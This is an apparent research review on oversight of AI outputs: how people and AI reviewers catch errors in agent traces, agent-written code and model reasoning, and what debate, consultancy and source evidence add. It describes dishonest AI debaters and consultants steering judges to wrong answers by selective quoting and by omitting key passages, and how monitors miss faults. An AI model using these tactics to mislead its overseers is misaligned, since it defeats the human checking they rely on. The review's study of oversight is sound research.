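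With the standard display, people were more confident when they accepted a correct answer (an average rating of 5.05) than when they accepted a wrong one (3.64). With the new display, the averages were 4.71 for correct answers and 4.82 for wrong ones. The ratings would therefore have been some help to a team that rechecked low-confidence approvals with the standard display, but no help with the new one. These averages also come from few judgements, but they suggest a drawback of the new display that accuracy doesn't measure.

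Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that the prominent green ticks contributed to the false confidence. Participants also tended to check what was easy to check. Nine of the 12 mentioned checking things like calculations, but they missed errors elsewhere. In *FinVerify*, checking calculations would have caught very few of the financial agents' errors. Participants could use a browser, and many redid the task themselves, which may have hidden some of the difference between the displays.

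HANSEL, a system that Zhang, Hwang and Nam built, uses a language model to pick out the pages behind an agent's answer. It then opens them as live pages in the state in which the agent saw them, with the relevant parts highlighted. An ordinary link often opens a page without the search terms and filters that the agent had set. In one run, the agent had looked for apartments in Highland Park when the user wanted Detroit. A reviewer could see the wrong city in the search box and correct it there.

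Fourteen people each reviewed eight answers, half of them wrong, and submitted what they thought was the right answer for each task. They used HANSEL for half of the tasks and a display with ordinary source links for the other half. They could see the agent's steps in both.

| Result | Source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer submitted when the agent was wrong | 17 of 28 (61%) | 19 of 28 (68%) |
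| Right answer submitted when the agent was right | 25 of 28 (89%) | 27 of 28 (96%) |
| Time on tasks answered correctly | 168 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Confidence, from 1 to 7 | 4.82 | 6.05 |

The differences in time and confidence were statistically significant, but the difference in overall accuracy was not. The third study found much the same pattern. Across the two studies, reviewers correctly handled 32 of 52 wrong answers with the new displays and 30 of 52 with the older ones, though combining the results is crude because the tasks differed.

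The time savings may have come partly from reviewers skipping an independent check. With source links, people often repeated the agent's steps in their own browser. Only 2 of the 42 successful reviews stayed inside the tool, compared with 23 of 46 with HANSEL. Zhang, Hwang and Nam also saw some participants accept the answer after checking only that the agent had taken the expected actions. HANSEL's selection found 86% of the pages that the human annotators had marked, so a reviewer who relies on it completely will sometimes miss the page that matters.

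### Six layouts for a model's reasoning

People may also prefer a display that doesn't help them find errors. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) asked 50 people recruited in university classes to judge GPT-5's solutions to problems in arithmetic, logic and factual reasoning. The researchers planted a single error in some of the solutions. The material was text the model wrote, which this report calls an explanation rather than a trace.

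Each participant saw all six formats. Lim and colleagues treat one of them, produced by a prompt that asked for the answer directly, as their baseline. But the solutions in that format still contained steps, and participants could point to the step they thought was wrong, so the experiment had no output-only condition.

| Format | Chosen as most helpful | Faulty reasoning flagged | Correct reasoning flagged | Right step identified |
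|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 6% | 25 of 26 | 3 of 24 | 15 of 25 |
| Step by step | 22% | 22 of 24 | 2 of 26 | 21 of 22 |
| Several attempts and a vote | 0% | 43 of 46 | 13 of 104 | 30 of 41 |
| Plan, then solution | 26% | 23 of 24 | 5 of 26 | 12 of 21 |
| Series of smaller questions | 22% | 24 of 26 | 5 of 24 | 19 of 21 |
| Solution based on a template | 14% | 26 of 27 | 4 of 23 | 12 of 23 |

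The other 10% saw no difference in helpfulness. The last column covers only cases where people flagged a particular step in faulty reasoning.

Lim and colleagues conclude that plain step-by-step reasoning supports error detection better than the more structured formats that people prefer. Their results support this for locating an error. People who flagged a step chose the right one in 21 of 22 cases with step-by-step reasoning, but in only 12 of 21 with the most popular format, a plan followed by a solution. The formats differed little in how often people noticed that an error existed, with rates of 92% to 96%. Lim and colleagues also warn of more false alarms with the preferred formats, but they base this on differences such as 5 of 24 against 2 of 26, which could easily be due to chance.

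These catch rates, above 90%, are hard to compare with the rates closer to half that the other studies found for agents' work, because the solutions here averaged fewer than four steps. Participants also saw six solutions to the same problem, some correct and some faulty, so they could find an error just by noticing where the solutions disagreed. Someone reviewing an agent usually has only one run to look at.

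### Where the checking of an agent's code breaks down

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) followed reviewers step by step as they looked for errors. Each of 36 people used a coding agent to write six short Python functions. Two of the six had a silent defect, meaning the code was wrong but passed the task's checks. The instructions warned that these checks covered only basic functionality. People found and fixed 28 of 71 silent defects.

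One function had to add up a club member's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds. Rerunning the supplied example or testing a cancelled charge might not reveal this error, but a test with a charge and an equal refund would reveal it because the balance should be zero.

The 43 failures break down as follows:

| What happened | Cases |
|---|---|
| Relied on the supplied checks alone | 6 |
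| Checked only in general ways, such as rerunning the example or asking the agent to check its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect but did not recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but did not fix it | 4 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, people never had the evidence that would have exposed the defect. When they did produce it, they recognised the defect in 30 of 35 cases. A display that ran the right test for them might still not solve most of the problem. Someone who thinks of testing a refund already knows what the balance should be, but a person who sees the wrong balance in a long list of test results may not realise that it's wrong.

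In 34 of the 43 failures, people rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. They took 10.8 minutes on average when they resolved a defect and 5.8 minutes when they didn't. Beginners resolved 17% of the defects and advanced programmers 57%, though these groups had only six and seven people.

A visible failure may make people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. People resolved a silent defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came directly after a task in which the supplied checks had failed. They did so in 1 of 11 cases when a task with correct code came in between. Only six people contributed to the second figure, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

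An alternative is to prevent some errors before the agent starts. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 people supervise agents on live websites using four strategies. Problematic actions were less common with plan-based strategies, but people's ability to correct such actions once they were visible did not improve as much. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that developers already try to prevent errors by configuring agents to avoid particular mistakes and revising the plan before the agent carries it out.

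### Following a wrong diagnosis with the readings in view

The five cases in which people produced the evidence and misread it resemble errors that long predate language models. Researchers in aviation and medicine call the general problem automation bias. *Michael is better than Mehmet*, a paper on automated advice in hiring, quotes a definition that distinguishes omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the system didn't detect it, from commission errors, in which they follow a wrong instruction or recommendation.

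In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (2012), Dietrich Manzey, Juliane Reichenbach and Linda Onnasch found that failing to look at the raw data only partly explained commission errors. Some people who received a wrong automated diagnosis of a fault opened the readings that contradicted it and followed the diagnosis anyway. The researchers suggested that people may discount the contradictory readings, or look at them without taking them in.

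More recent medical studies show a similar pattern. According to *Black Box Warning*, a paper on language models in infectious disease medicine, clinicians in one study accepted wrong automated diagnoses of an irregular heartbeat in a quarter of cases. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

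| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These differences may overstate the harm compared with having no AI system, because correct suggestions may have raised the figures in the first column. The AI system was also simulated, and its suggestions were often wrong. But the radiologists had the evidence in front of them, the mammogram itself, and were trained to read it. They did not have to search a long log or click on a link. Even the most experienced group rated fewer than half of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was wrong.

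## Debate experiments with a judge who cannot see the source

The radiologists received a single suggestion that nobody argued against, whereas each side in a debate has an opponent. In many debate experiments, the debaters can read a text that the judge cannot see, so the judge learns about it only from what they say and quote. The judge starts with as little evidence as a reviewer in output-only review, then receives small pieces of it from two debaters who both want to win. The results bear on how much selected evidence helps a reviewer and whether the arguments around it also help.

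### Choosing which pixels to show

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) wanted a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for people to judge directly. They hoped that lying in a debate would be harder than refuting a lie, because an opponent can steer the dispute towards something the judge can check.

One of their examples is counting prime numbers. Suppose a debater claims that there are 173 primes up to 1,024, when there are 172. The debater must also state the count for each half of the range. The opponent points to a half with a wrong count, the debater splits that half the same way, and after ten splits they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to test that number.

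Irving and colleagues tried a simpler game with images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network trained to recognise a digit from a few random pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, and one claimed the right digit while the other claimed a wrong one. They took turns revealing a pixel to the judge, four or six in total. They could choose which pixels to reveal but could not change them.

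| How the pixels were chosen | Right digit wins, 4 pixels | Right digit wins, 6 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| At random, with no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| By the two programs, with the dishonest one free to change its claim | 59.7% | 74.4% |
| By the two programs, with the dishonest one committed to a digit | 85.2% | 88.9% |

The judge's accuracy was 26 percentage points higher with four pixels from the strictest version of the debate than with six random pixels. Commitment mattered because an honest program can choose pixels to rule out a 3 only if its opponent has already committed to claiming a 3. The scoring also put the honest program at a disadvantage, because it lost an image if any of the nine possible lies fooled the judge.

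The lies that worked were mostly claims that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues think the rules caused this, because the programs could reveal only pixels with ink. The best proof that a digit is not an 8 would be a blank pixel where an 8 has ink. Quotations have a similar weakness, since a debater cannot quote what a story leaves out.

No version of the game had one program choose all the pixels, so the results can't show how much of the gain came from having an opponent and how much came from having any honest, well-informed selector.

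### Short debates in which only the excerpts helped

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested debate with human judges. The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, most of them science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Writers who had read a story argued for a right or a wrong answer in up to 500 characters and picked one to three excerpts to support it. The 194 judges had only 90 seconds to look at the material for each question, which always included the whole story.

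Some judges saw only the story, some also saw both writers' excerpts, and some saw the excerpts and the arguments. Judges were most accurate with the excerpts but not the arguments, and least accurate with only the story. They were also faster with the excerpts, typically taking 54 seconds compared with 69. So the excerpts were useful, even though a writer arguing for a wrong answer had picked half of them. The arguments added no clear benefit.

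One possible reason is that neither writer had answered the other. A follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), added counter-arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes. Judges who saw only excerpts chose the right answer 74.8% of the time. The figure was 72.8% when judges also saw the arguments and 72.2% after they read the counter-arguments. Wrong choices rose from about 17% to about 21%, and judges abstained in the remaining cases. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the researchers changed the scoring to discourage guessing, judges chose the wrong answer about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

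These judges could skim the story, so they may have had little reason to rely on what the writers said. Later experiments hid the story from their judges.

### A debate about a hidden story

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used the same collection of questions but let judges see only the parts of the story that the debaters quoted. The study used questions that most people had answered wrongly after 45 seconds with the story but everyone had answered correctly with unlimited time.

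One question was why Pashkov, a Russian spy in "The Cool War", sells small arms to some Cubans. The right answer was that he wanted to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans, and the wrong answer was that he wanted them to cause trouble for the Americans.

A debate begins with the judge stating how likely each answer is, in this case 50% each. Each debater then writes an opening statement without seeing the other's. A statement can have up to 750 characters, of which up to 250 can be quotations. The interface highlights quotations in yellow, so the judge knows they are word for word. The judge reads both statements, asks questions and gives new probabilities. The judge can then stop or accept a small penalty for another round, in which the debaters reply in turn.

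In the opening round of this debate, the debater with the wrong answer quoted Pashkov telling the Cubans, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States." The judge moved to 70% confidence in the wrong answer. Two rounds later, the other debater quoted a passage in which Pashkov, who has taken an invoice from the Cubans, leaves it in a stolen car, and another in which the authorities find it. The judge moved to 99% confidence in the right answer.

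In the comparison consultancies, a single adviser defended a wrong answer half the time. The consultant could write and quote twice as much per round as a debater, so the judge could receive as much material as in a debate. For the same question, a consultant argued for the wrong answer and kept returning to the line about a disturbance. The consultant quoted a passage in which Pashkov pockets an invoice, but not the later one that explains why. When the judge asked what evidence a dishonest debater would use for the other answer, the consultant mentioned the Cubans' arrest but not the planted invoice. The judge then asked for the story's opening and closing lines, which didn't help, and chose the wrong answer with 60% confidence. Michael and colleagues picked this pair of transcripts because the contrast was clear, so it isn't typical.

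In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024), software searches the story for each quotation the debating models use and labels it verified or unverified, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. Software can check the quotes in an ordinary answer in much the same way. The judge is told to trust only verified quotations, but model judges sometimes believed unverified ones.

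A verified quotation can still mislead, but an opponent can respond by quoting the next sentence.

### Accuracy with and without an opponent

The table gives judges' accuracy in the two studies. In all these experiments one of two answers was right.

| Judges and debaters | Question only | Consultancy | Debate | Whole story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues: people judging people | – | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
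| Michael and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| Khan and colleagues: people judging GPT-4 Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (other readers) |
| Khan and colleagues: models judging GPT-4 Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

With half of the answers wrong, an accuracy of 84% corresponds to a discrimination of 68 points, and 74% to 48 points.

For human debaters, the advantage of debate was barely statistically significant. The comparison was not perfectly controlled, because the researchers started the consultancies four months after the debates and the group of debaters and judges changed in that time. The advantage remained narrowly significant when they allowed for differences between judges.

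Judges saw more of the story in consultancies than in debates, but their verdicts were worse. Consultants quoted 402 new characters of text per round, compared with 362 in debates, and consultancies lasted 4.0 rounds, compared with 2.7 for debates. By the end, judges had seen 5.8% of the story in consultancies and 3.5% in debates.

The errors suggest why. In 13 of the 25 consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In debates, an opponent usually supplied it. In the 24 debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater failed to present important evidence in 11 and the judge overlooked a clear argument in 9, though a debate could have both problems.

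GPT-4 was a poor debater. It quoted only 127 new characters per round, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations. Judges also rated it much worse than human debaters at responding to the other side's arguments. Having an opponent made no detectable difference when GPT-4 debated. This fits the idea that an opponent is useful only for the evidence it brings, but GPT-4's weak replies could also explain the result.

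GPT-4 was also bad at defending wrong answers. Judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers it defended as a consultant and 26% of the right ones. When people were the consultants, judges rejected 60% of the wrong answers. A reviewer's success with a clumsy adviser may therefore be weak evidence of how the reviewer would do with a skilled one.

Khan and colleagues used a stronger model and made it more persuasive by having it write 16 versions of each turn, from which a second model picked the one most likely to convince a judge. Debate then helped both human and model judges. Verdicts became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did.

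This matters for ordinary review because someone deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in the position of a judge in a consultancy, as Zhang and colleagues point out. The experiments are harsher than ordinary use, though, because they make the consultant defend a wrong answer half the time.

In the experiment by Khan and colleagues, people who could question the debaters were just as accurate as those who read a finished transcript.

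### Removing the quotations or the arguments

Khan and colleagues also tested quotations and arguments separately, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. The judge was least accurate when the debaters could only argue, because without quotations they could more easily make things up. It was most accurate when they could only quote, because adding arguments helped the side with the wrong answer. The same pattern appeared in consultancy.

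This agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which people did best when they saw excerpts without arguments. It also resembles the result of the experiment with animal articles, where people caught far fewer errors when shown a model's explanation than when shown passages from the article.

The human judges in the study by Khan and colleagues seem to have known to trust the quotations more than the arguments. Of the 16 who answered a survey, 13 said they relied mostly on quotations. But the researchers didn't test quotations alone on people, who might struggle to follow a few disconnected sentences from a confusing story. They kept the arguments in their main experiments partly because people find them more natural to read.

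Most of the errors again involved missing passages. In 74% of the consultancies that people judged wrongly, the judge had failed to get key evidence from a dishonest consultant. In 67% of the debates they judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen poor quotations. Often the story contained a sentence that would have settled the question, but the debater never quoted it.

### Judges who lack no document

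If debate works by delivering missing evidence, it should help less when the judge already has everything the debaters have. Khan and colleagues found this in earlier tests, where GPT-4 judged debates between copies of itself on ten sets of questions with no hidden text. On nine of the sets, GPT-4 was less accurate as a judge than when it answered the questions itself using the best of several standard prompts.

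Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, ran a broader comparison in which Gemini 1.5 Pro debated nine sets of questions before four judge models, three of them weaker than itself. Three sets came with an article that only the debaters could read. On these, every judge except the weakest did better with debate than with consultancy or when answering alone without the article. But all four judges did best when they could read the article themselves.

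Five other sets had text questions on subjects such as mathematics and logic, with no article for anyone to read. On these, judges still did better with debate than with consultancy, but the advantage of debate over answering alone mostly disappeared. GPT-3.5 gained from debate, Gemini 1.0 Pro did not gain significantly, and the weakest and strongest judges did better answering alone. On the ninth set, which included images, results with debate and answering alone did not differ significantly.

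Kenton and colleagues also looked at cases in which the consultant argued for the answer it would have chosen, which is closer to how people use AI systems. Judges believed the consultant about equally often whether it was right or wrong. When an opponent argued the other side, judges rejected many more of the wrong answers but also some more of the right ones.

Whether that exchange improves overall accuracy depends on how often the model is wrong. If a share *e* of its answers is wrong, an opponent raises accuracy only when

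*e* × (rise in catch rate) > (1 − *e*) × (rise in false alarm rate).

On the questions with an article, the model chose the right answer 88% of the time, so adding an opponent would improve accuracy only if the catch rate rose more than seven times as much as the false alarm rate. Consultancy was more accurate on these questions. On the image questions, where the model was right 71% of the time, the catch rate would need to rise only 2.4 times as much. Where missed errors do the most harm, an opponent can be worth having even if accuracy falls.

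In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) gave the judge both the task and the proposed answer, so nothing was hidden. The tasks were programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles that require working out a rule from examples. One copy of a strong model wrote and defended an answer. In the debates, another copy agreed or disagreed with the first, and a weaker model gave the verdict.

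| Strong model and judge | Task | Change with a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 points |
| Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 points |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points |

The score is macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right answers and wrong ones. With a simpler prompt, the gain for the first pair was 7.3 points. In the three pairs that gained, the judge's catch rate rose by 7 to 10 points and its false alarm rate hardly changed. So the critic helped the judge tell wrong answers from right ones and didn't just make it more likely to call any answer wrong.

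Elasky and colleagues found that in the three pairs that gained, the critic was clearly better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the two pairs that did not gain, the critic was about as good as the judge, and the judge tended to summarise the critic's objection without testing it. Elasky and colleagues present this pattern as a hypothesis, since five pairs are too few to establish a rule.

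### Judges who already have an opinion

A judge may also start a debate with a belief that quotations won't change. Irving and colleagues worried that people would judge arguments by whether they liked the conclusion. The story experiments mostly avoided this problem, because nobody has firm views about an obscure story they haven't read. In 91% of the debates run by Michael and colleagues, the judge's starting probabilities were between 45% and 55%. Even so, a dishonest debater or consultant had exploited the judge's false intuitions in about a quarter of the cases that ended in a wrong verdict.

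In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) deliberately included judges who started out wrong. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For example, someone who believes supersonic airliners never existed is likely to get a question about US policy towards them wrong. About half of the judges began with such a false general belief. The judges answered a question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and answered again.

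With debate, people's accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a single consultant, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance. The improvement with debate was statistically significant, but judges went from worse than guessing to being right only 15 points more often than wrong. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve. Judging from the percentages, there were about 92 judges of debates and 80 of consultancies. With groups that small, the nine-point difference in final accuracy could easily be due to chance, so the experiment is better evidence that debate can change mistaken opinions than that it beats consultancy.

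People who were less confident at the start gained more. Carro and colleagues also asked some judges about a related subject after the debate, to see whether the correction carried over. Accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%. The researchers describe this as a transferable benefit, but the increase was not statistically significant in their own test.

Results for model judges were mixed. When they were not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% with debate, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that could be due to chance. In most other settings, debate did not help model judges nearly as much as it helped people. These two models already knew most of the answers, so the debaters had few facts to give them. People knew much less about the topics, although no document was hidden from them.

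### How far missing evidence explains the results

Several comparisons help separate what quotations, arguments and an opponent each contribute.

| What was added | Experiment | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Quotations from both sides | Parrish and colleagues, people with 90 seconds | Better |
| Quotations from both sides | Khan and colleagues, model judge | Better |
| Arguments, on top of quotations | Parrish and colleagues, people | No clear gain |
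| Arguments, on top of quotations | Khan and colleagues, model judge | Worse |
| An opponent, hidden story | Michael and colleagues, human debaters | 10 points better |
| An opponent, hidden story | Khan and colleagues, people and models | 10 and 22 points better |
| Replies to the other side | Parrish and colleagues, people | No gain |
| Further rounds of debate | Kenton and colleagues, model judges | No gain |
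| Rebuttals after the first critique | Elasky and colleagues, model judges | No gain |

In the first round of a debate about a story the judge cannot see, the two debaters write without seeing each other's statements, so the judge has two separate one-sided cases. Model judges did about as well with those as with a full debate, which is surprising if debate helps because the debaters answer each other. In the tests by Khan and colleagues, model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and weaker ones got worse if the debate went on.

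Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from having an opponent who also selects evidence. A dishonest consultant can leave out the passage about the planted invoice, but an opponent has a strong reason to include it. This also explains how debate judges could do better than consultancy judges despite seeing less of the story. The theory of persuasion predicts the same advantage.

The results of Elasky and colleagues don't fit the narrowest version of this account, because the judge could see everything. But the critics in their experiments often supplied something the judge had not worked out, though it could have, such as an input that made a program fail. In a wider sense, missing evidence includes facts that are available in principle but take effort or skill to find, like the refund test that many people did not think of when they checked an agent's code.

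The wider version also explains why a critic no better than the judge did not help, but it is harder to test because almost any useful remark could count as evidence the judge lacked. A stricter experiment would separate critiques that contain a new checkable fact from those that only reinterpret what the judge can already see. If the second kind also improved verdicts, the benefit of debate would not come only from new evidence.

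Most of the models in the hidden-story experiments are from 2023 and 2024. Current models can probably find better quotations and write more convincing lies. The experiments give some reason to expect that debate would work better with such models and consultancy would work less well, but this evidence covers only the range of ability tested.

### Debate compared with the whole text

Judges who can read the source do better than judges who get only a debate about it. All four model judges in the study by Kenton and colleagues did best with the article, and the model judge in the study by Khan and colleagues scored 92.5% with the story and 76% with a debate. The gap was smaller for people, who scored 88% with a debate, compared with 89% for other readers who had the story. The true gap is probably larger, because the 89% covers a broader set of questions, while Khan and colleagues kept only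 those that every careful reader had answered correctly.

Reading the source takes time, though. The debates and consultancies run by Michael and colleagues averaged about 1,000 words, a fraction of the length of the stories. Most readers who had only 45 seconds with the story got these questions wrong. Debate could therefore be useful when a source is too long for the reviewer to read, such as several years of company filings. For a document of a few pages, a second adviser would be worthwhile only if it saved the reviewer a lot of searching.

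None of these experiments gave people unlimited time with the source and then added a debate for half of them. An organisation whose reviewers already have the documents would need that comparison. Parrish and colleagues came closest, but their judges had at most a few minutes to divide between the story and the arguments.

None of the experiments compared quotations from two debaters with an equal amount of text from a neutral search. The three passages in the experiment with animal articles came from such a search. If neutral passages worked as well as the debaters' quotations, a reviewer could get most of the benefit of debate from ordinary search software. The debaters' quotations should work better when a wrong answer has plausible support in the text, because a search based on that answer will tend to find the support and miss the passage that refutes it.

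It is also unclear whether the second adviser has to be a separate model. One model could present the best quotations for and against its own answer. Si and colleagues tried something similar with explanations for and against a claim. The debate experiments suggest it would be better to test verified quotations without commentary, with people as judges and wrong answers as rare as they are in practice.

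## Experiments with AI reviewers given more or less evidence

An AI reviewer can judge the same answer once with the source and once without it, with no memory of the other review. People would remember the first review, so experiments with people have to compare different people or different answers. Researchers also put the source directly into the model's input, whereas a person might never open it. These experiments therefore come closest to isolating the effect of evidence on a verdict, although a model can still fail to use text in its input.

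### The same claims with and without the document

Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, compared AI reviews made with and without the source evidence on seven public datasets, keeping the model and the rest of the prompt the same. In one case, a user asked the average cost of adding a second floor to a house. The answering system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to tell. A reviewer that saw only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When also shown the passages, the same reviewer pointed out that one of them gave a price of $100 to $300 per square foot.

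The cleanest results come from 1,100 claims, 100 from each of 11 fact-checking datasets. People had labelled each claim by whether a document supported it. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 reviewed the claims.

| Measure | Claim only | Claim and document |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy (range across the three models) | 0.565 to 0.587 | 0.775 to 0.795 |
| Discrimination (derived) | 13 to 17 points | 55 to 59 points |
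| False alarm rate | 43% | 15% |
| Catch rate (derived) | 56% to 60% | 70% to 74% |

The paper gives one pair of false alarm rates, so the derived catch rates are ranges that would fit any of the three models. With the document, the false alarm rate fell by 28 points, while the catch rate rose by only 10 to 18. Without it, these reviewers rejected many correct claims, whereas many people simply trust the claims.

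The pattern was even more pronounced when the main reviewer, Gemini 2.5 Flash, checked sentences from news summaries. Without the article, it rejected 93% of the wrong sentences and 80% of the correct ones. With the article, it rejected 84% of the wrong sentences and 31% of the correct ones. Discrimination rose from 13 points to 54 even though the catch rate fell, so readers shown only the catch rate would wrongly conclude that the article had made the reviewer worse.

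The results for summaries are less certain than those for the 1,100 claims, because a second model had to decide whether each of the reviewer's complaints matched an error that people had marked. On another dataset, the conclusion depended on the matching rule. Under a generous rule, showing the reviewer the source raised the share of errors found from 65% to 91%. Under a strict rule, the share was 95% without the source and 92% with it. Kumar and colleagues therefore rest their main argument on results that need no matching.

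Using a stronger reviewer did not make up for the missing document. Opus costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as Gemini 2.5 Flash, but without the document the three models' balanced accuracies were within about two points of each other. The worst reviewer with the document easily beat the best one without it. This fits the limit set by total variation distance, since no reviewer can detect a difference that is absent from what it sees. However, a model also has background knowledge, so a future model that knew many more of the relevant facts could do better from the claim alone, and testing three models from a similar period can't rule that out.

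The document helped on average in all 11 datasets but made little difference in two other tests. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.614 to 0.639 for replies in a dialogue and from 0.689 to 0.700 for summaries of long documents. For the summaries, the reviewer seems to have had trouble using such a long source. Asking it to restate the source before judging lowered accuracy to 0.665.

The effect of showing the source also depended on the type of error. Kumar and colleagues sorted 49 types of error by whether a reader could spot them in the output alone. Showing the source raised the catch rate by an average of 21 points for errors that only the source could reveal, but lowered it by 10 points for errors visible in the output. The source may have drawn attention away from the wording. The pattern across all 49 types was weaker after excluding two sets of translation errors.

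Kumar and colleagues were less successful at connecting these results to a theory of control that W. Ross Ashby, a founder of cybernetics, set out in the 1950s. Of the 81 predictions they tested, 32 met the threshold they had set in advance, but the comparisons don't depend on the theory.

### What false alarms do when a model acts on them

Many systems send a reviewer's complaints back to the model, which then revises its work. A false alarm can therefore lead the model to change a correct answer to a wrong one.

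Kumar and colleagues tested reviewers with and without the source on answers from a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, which had answered 77% of a set of factual questions correctly. After one round of complaints from a reviewer without the source, 73% of its answers were correct. Telling the model to revise without giving it any complaints resulted in 74%, so the complaints may have done no more harm than the instruction to revise. Complaints from Gemini with the source resulted in 78%, a gain that could easily be due to chance. The source made a much larger difference when Claude Haiku 4.5 was the reviewer, with accuracy falling by 7 points without it and rising by 16 points with it.

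The damage was clearer for instructions with checkable requirements, such as a minimum length or a required keyword. Responses met 84% of the requirements before revision. They met 70% after the model revised them in response to complaints from a reviewer that saw only the response, compared with 87% when the model was simply told to revise. After the complaints, the model met 90 requirements it had previously missed but missed 331 it had previously met. Unlike a reviewer in ordinary output-only review, this one did not see the task. But in a smaller test where the reviewer saw the user's request with only the requirements removed, as if they were in a separate system prompt, the share of requirements met still fell by 8 points.

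### How much of the source a reviewer needs

For 166 answers to factual questions, Kumar and colleagues gave the reviewer only the three source sentences closest to each claim, which made up 11% of the source text. The catch rate was 91%, compared with 93% for the full source. False alarms rose from 3.36 to 3.73 per correct answer (a reviewer can make several complaints about one answer). People who checked facts about threatened animals also raised more false alarms when they saw three passages than when they had the full article. A short selection can easily omit a sentence that a correct statement depends on.

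When the reviewer saw the other 89% of the source without the selected sentences, false alarms nearly tripled. Adding irrelevant documents to the true source did much less harm, lowering the catch rate by 2 to 5 points even when there were ten of them. Numbering the sentences and requiring the reviewer to cite one for every complaint cut false alarms from 3.36 to 2.88 per answer and lowered the catch rate by only half a point.

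Some additions made reviews worse. One was the wrong document, taken from another question and about as long as the right one:

| What the reviewer saw | Catch rate | False alarms per correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 61% | 12.4 |
| Answer and wrong document | 76% | 20.9 |
| Answer and right document | 92% | 7.5 |

Giving the reviewer the wrong document raised its catch rate by 15 points, but only because it flagged more answers of every kind, including correct ones. In an experiment without correct answers, this would have looked like an improvement.

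Showing the reviewer a good human-written summary alongside the news article had a similar harmful effect, raising the false alarm rate for correct sentences from 31% to 70%. Two good summaries of an article can include different facts, and the reviewer apparently rejected true sentences because the human summary left them out. On questions with a single right answer, a reference answer helped a lot. Balanced accuracy was 0.645 with neither the source nor the reference, 0.852 with the source and 0.919 with the reference. Teams that already have reference answers can therefore give them to a reviewer for questions like these, but a reference summary is not good evidence of whether another summary is faithful to its source.

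### Catching faults that the reviewer cannot see

The wrong-document test shows how a reviewer can get credit for errors it did not detect. Mohammadi's *trajectory-judge* experiment examined this problem for reviewers of agents, using a simulated customer-support desk. The agent has to verify the customer, look up the order, read the policy, check whether the order is eligible, issue the refund or pass the case to a person, and reply. A script produced 100 correct runs. A program then made 300 faulty runs, 50 for each of six types of fault, by changing one step of a correct run and replaying it. Each faulty run has a "parent", the correct run it came from.

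Four of the six error types leave the final reply unchanged. For example, the agent may issue the correct refund without checking eligibility. Yet a reviewer that saw only the customer's request and the reply caught 34% to 76% of these errors, depending on the type.

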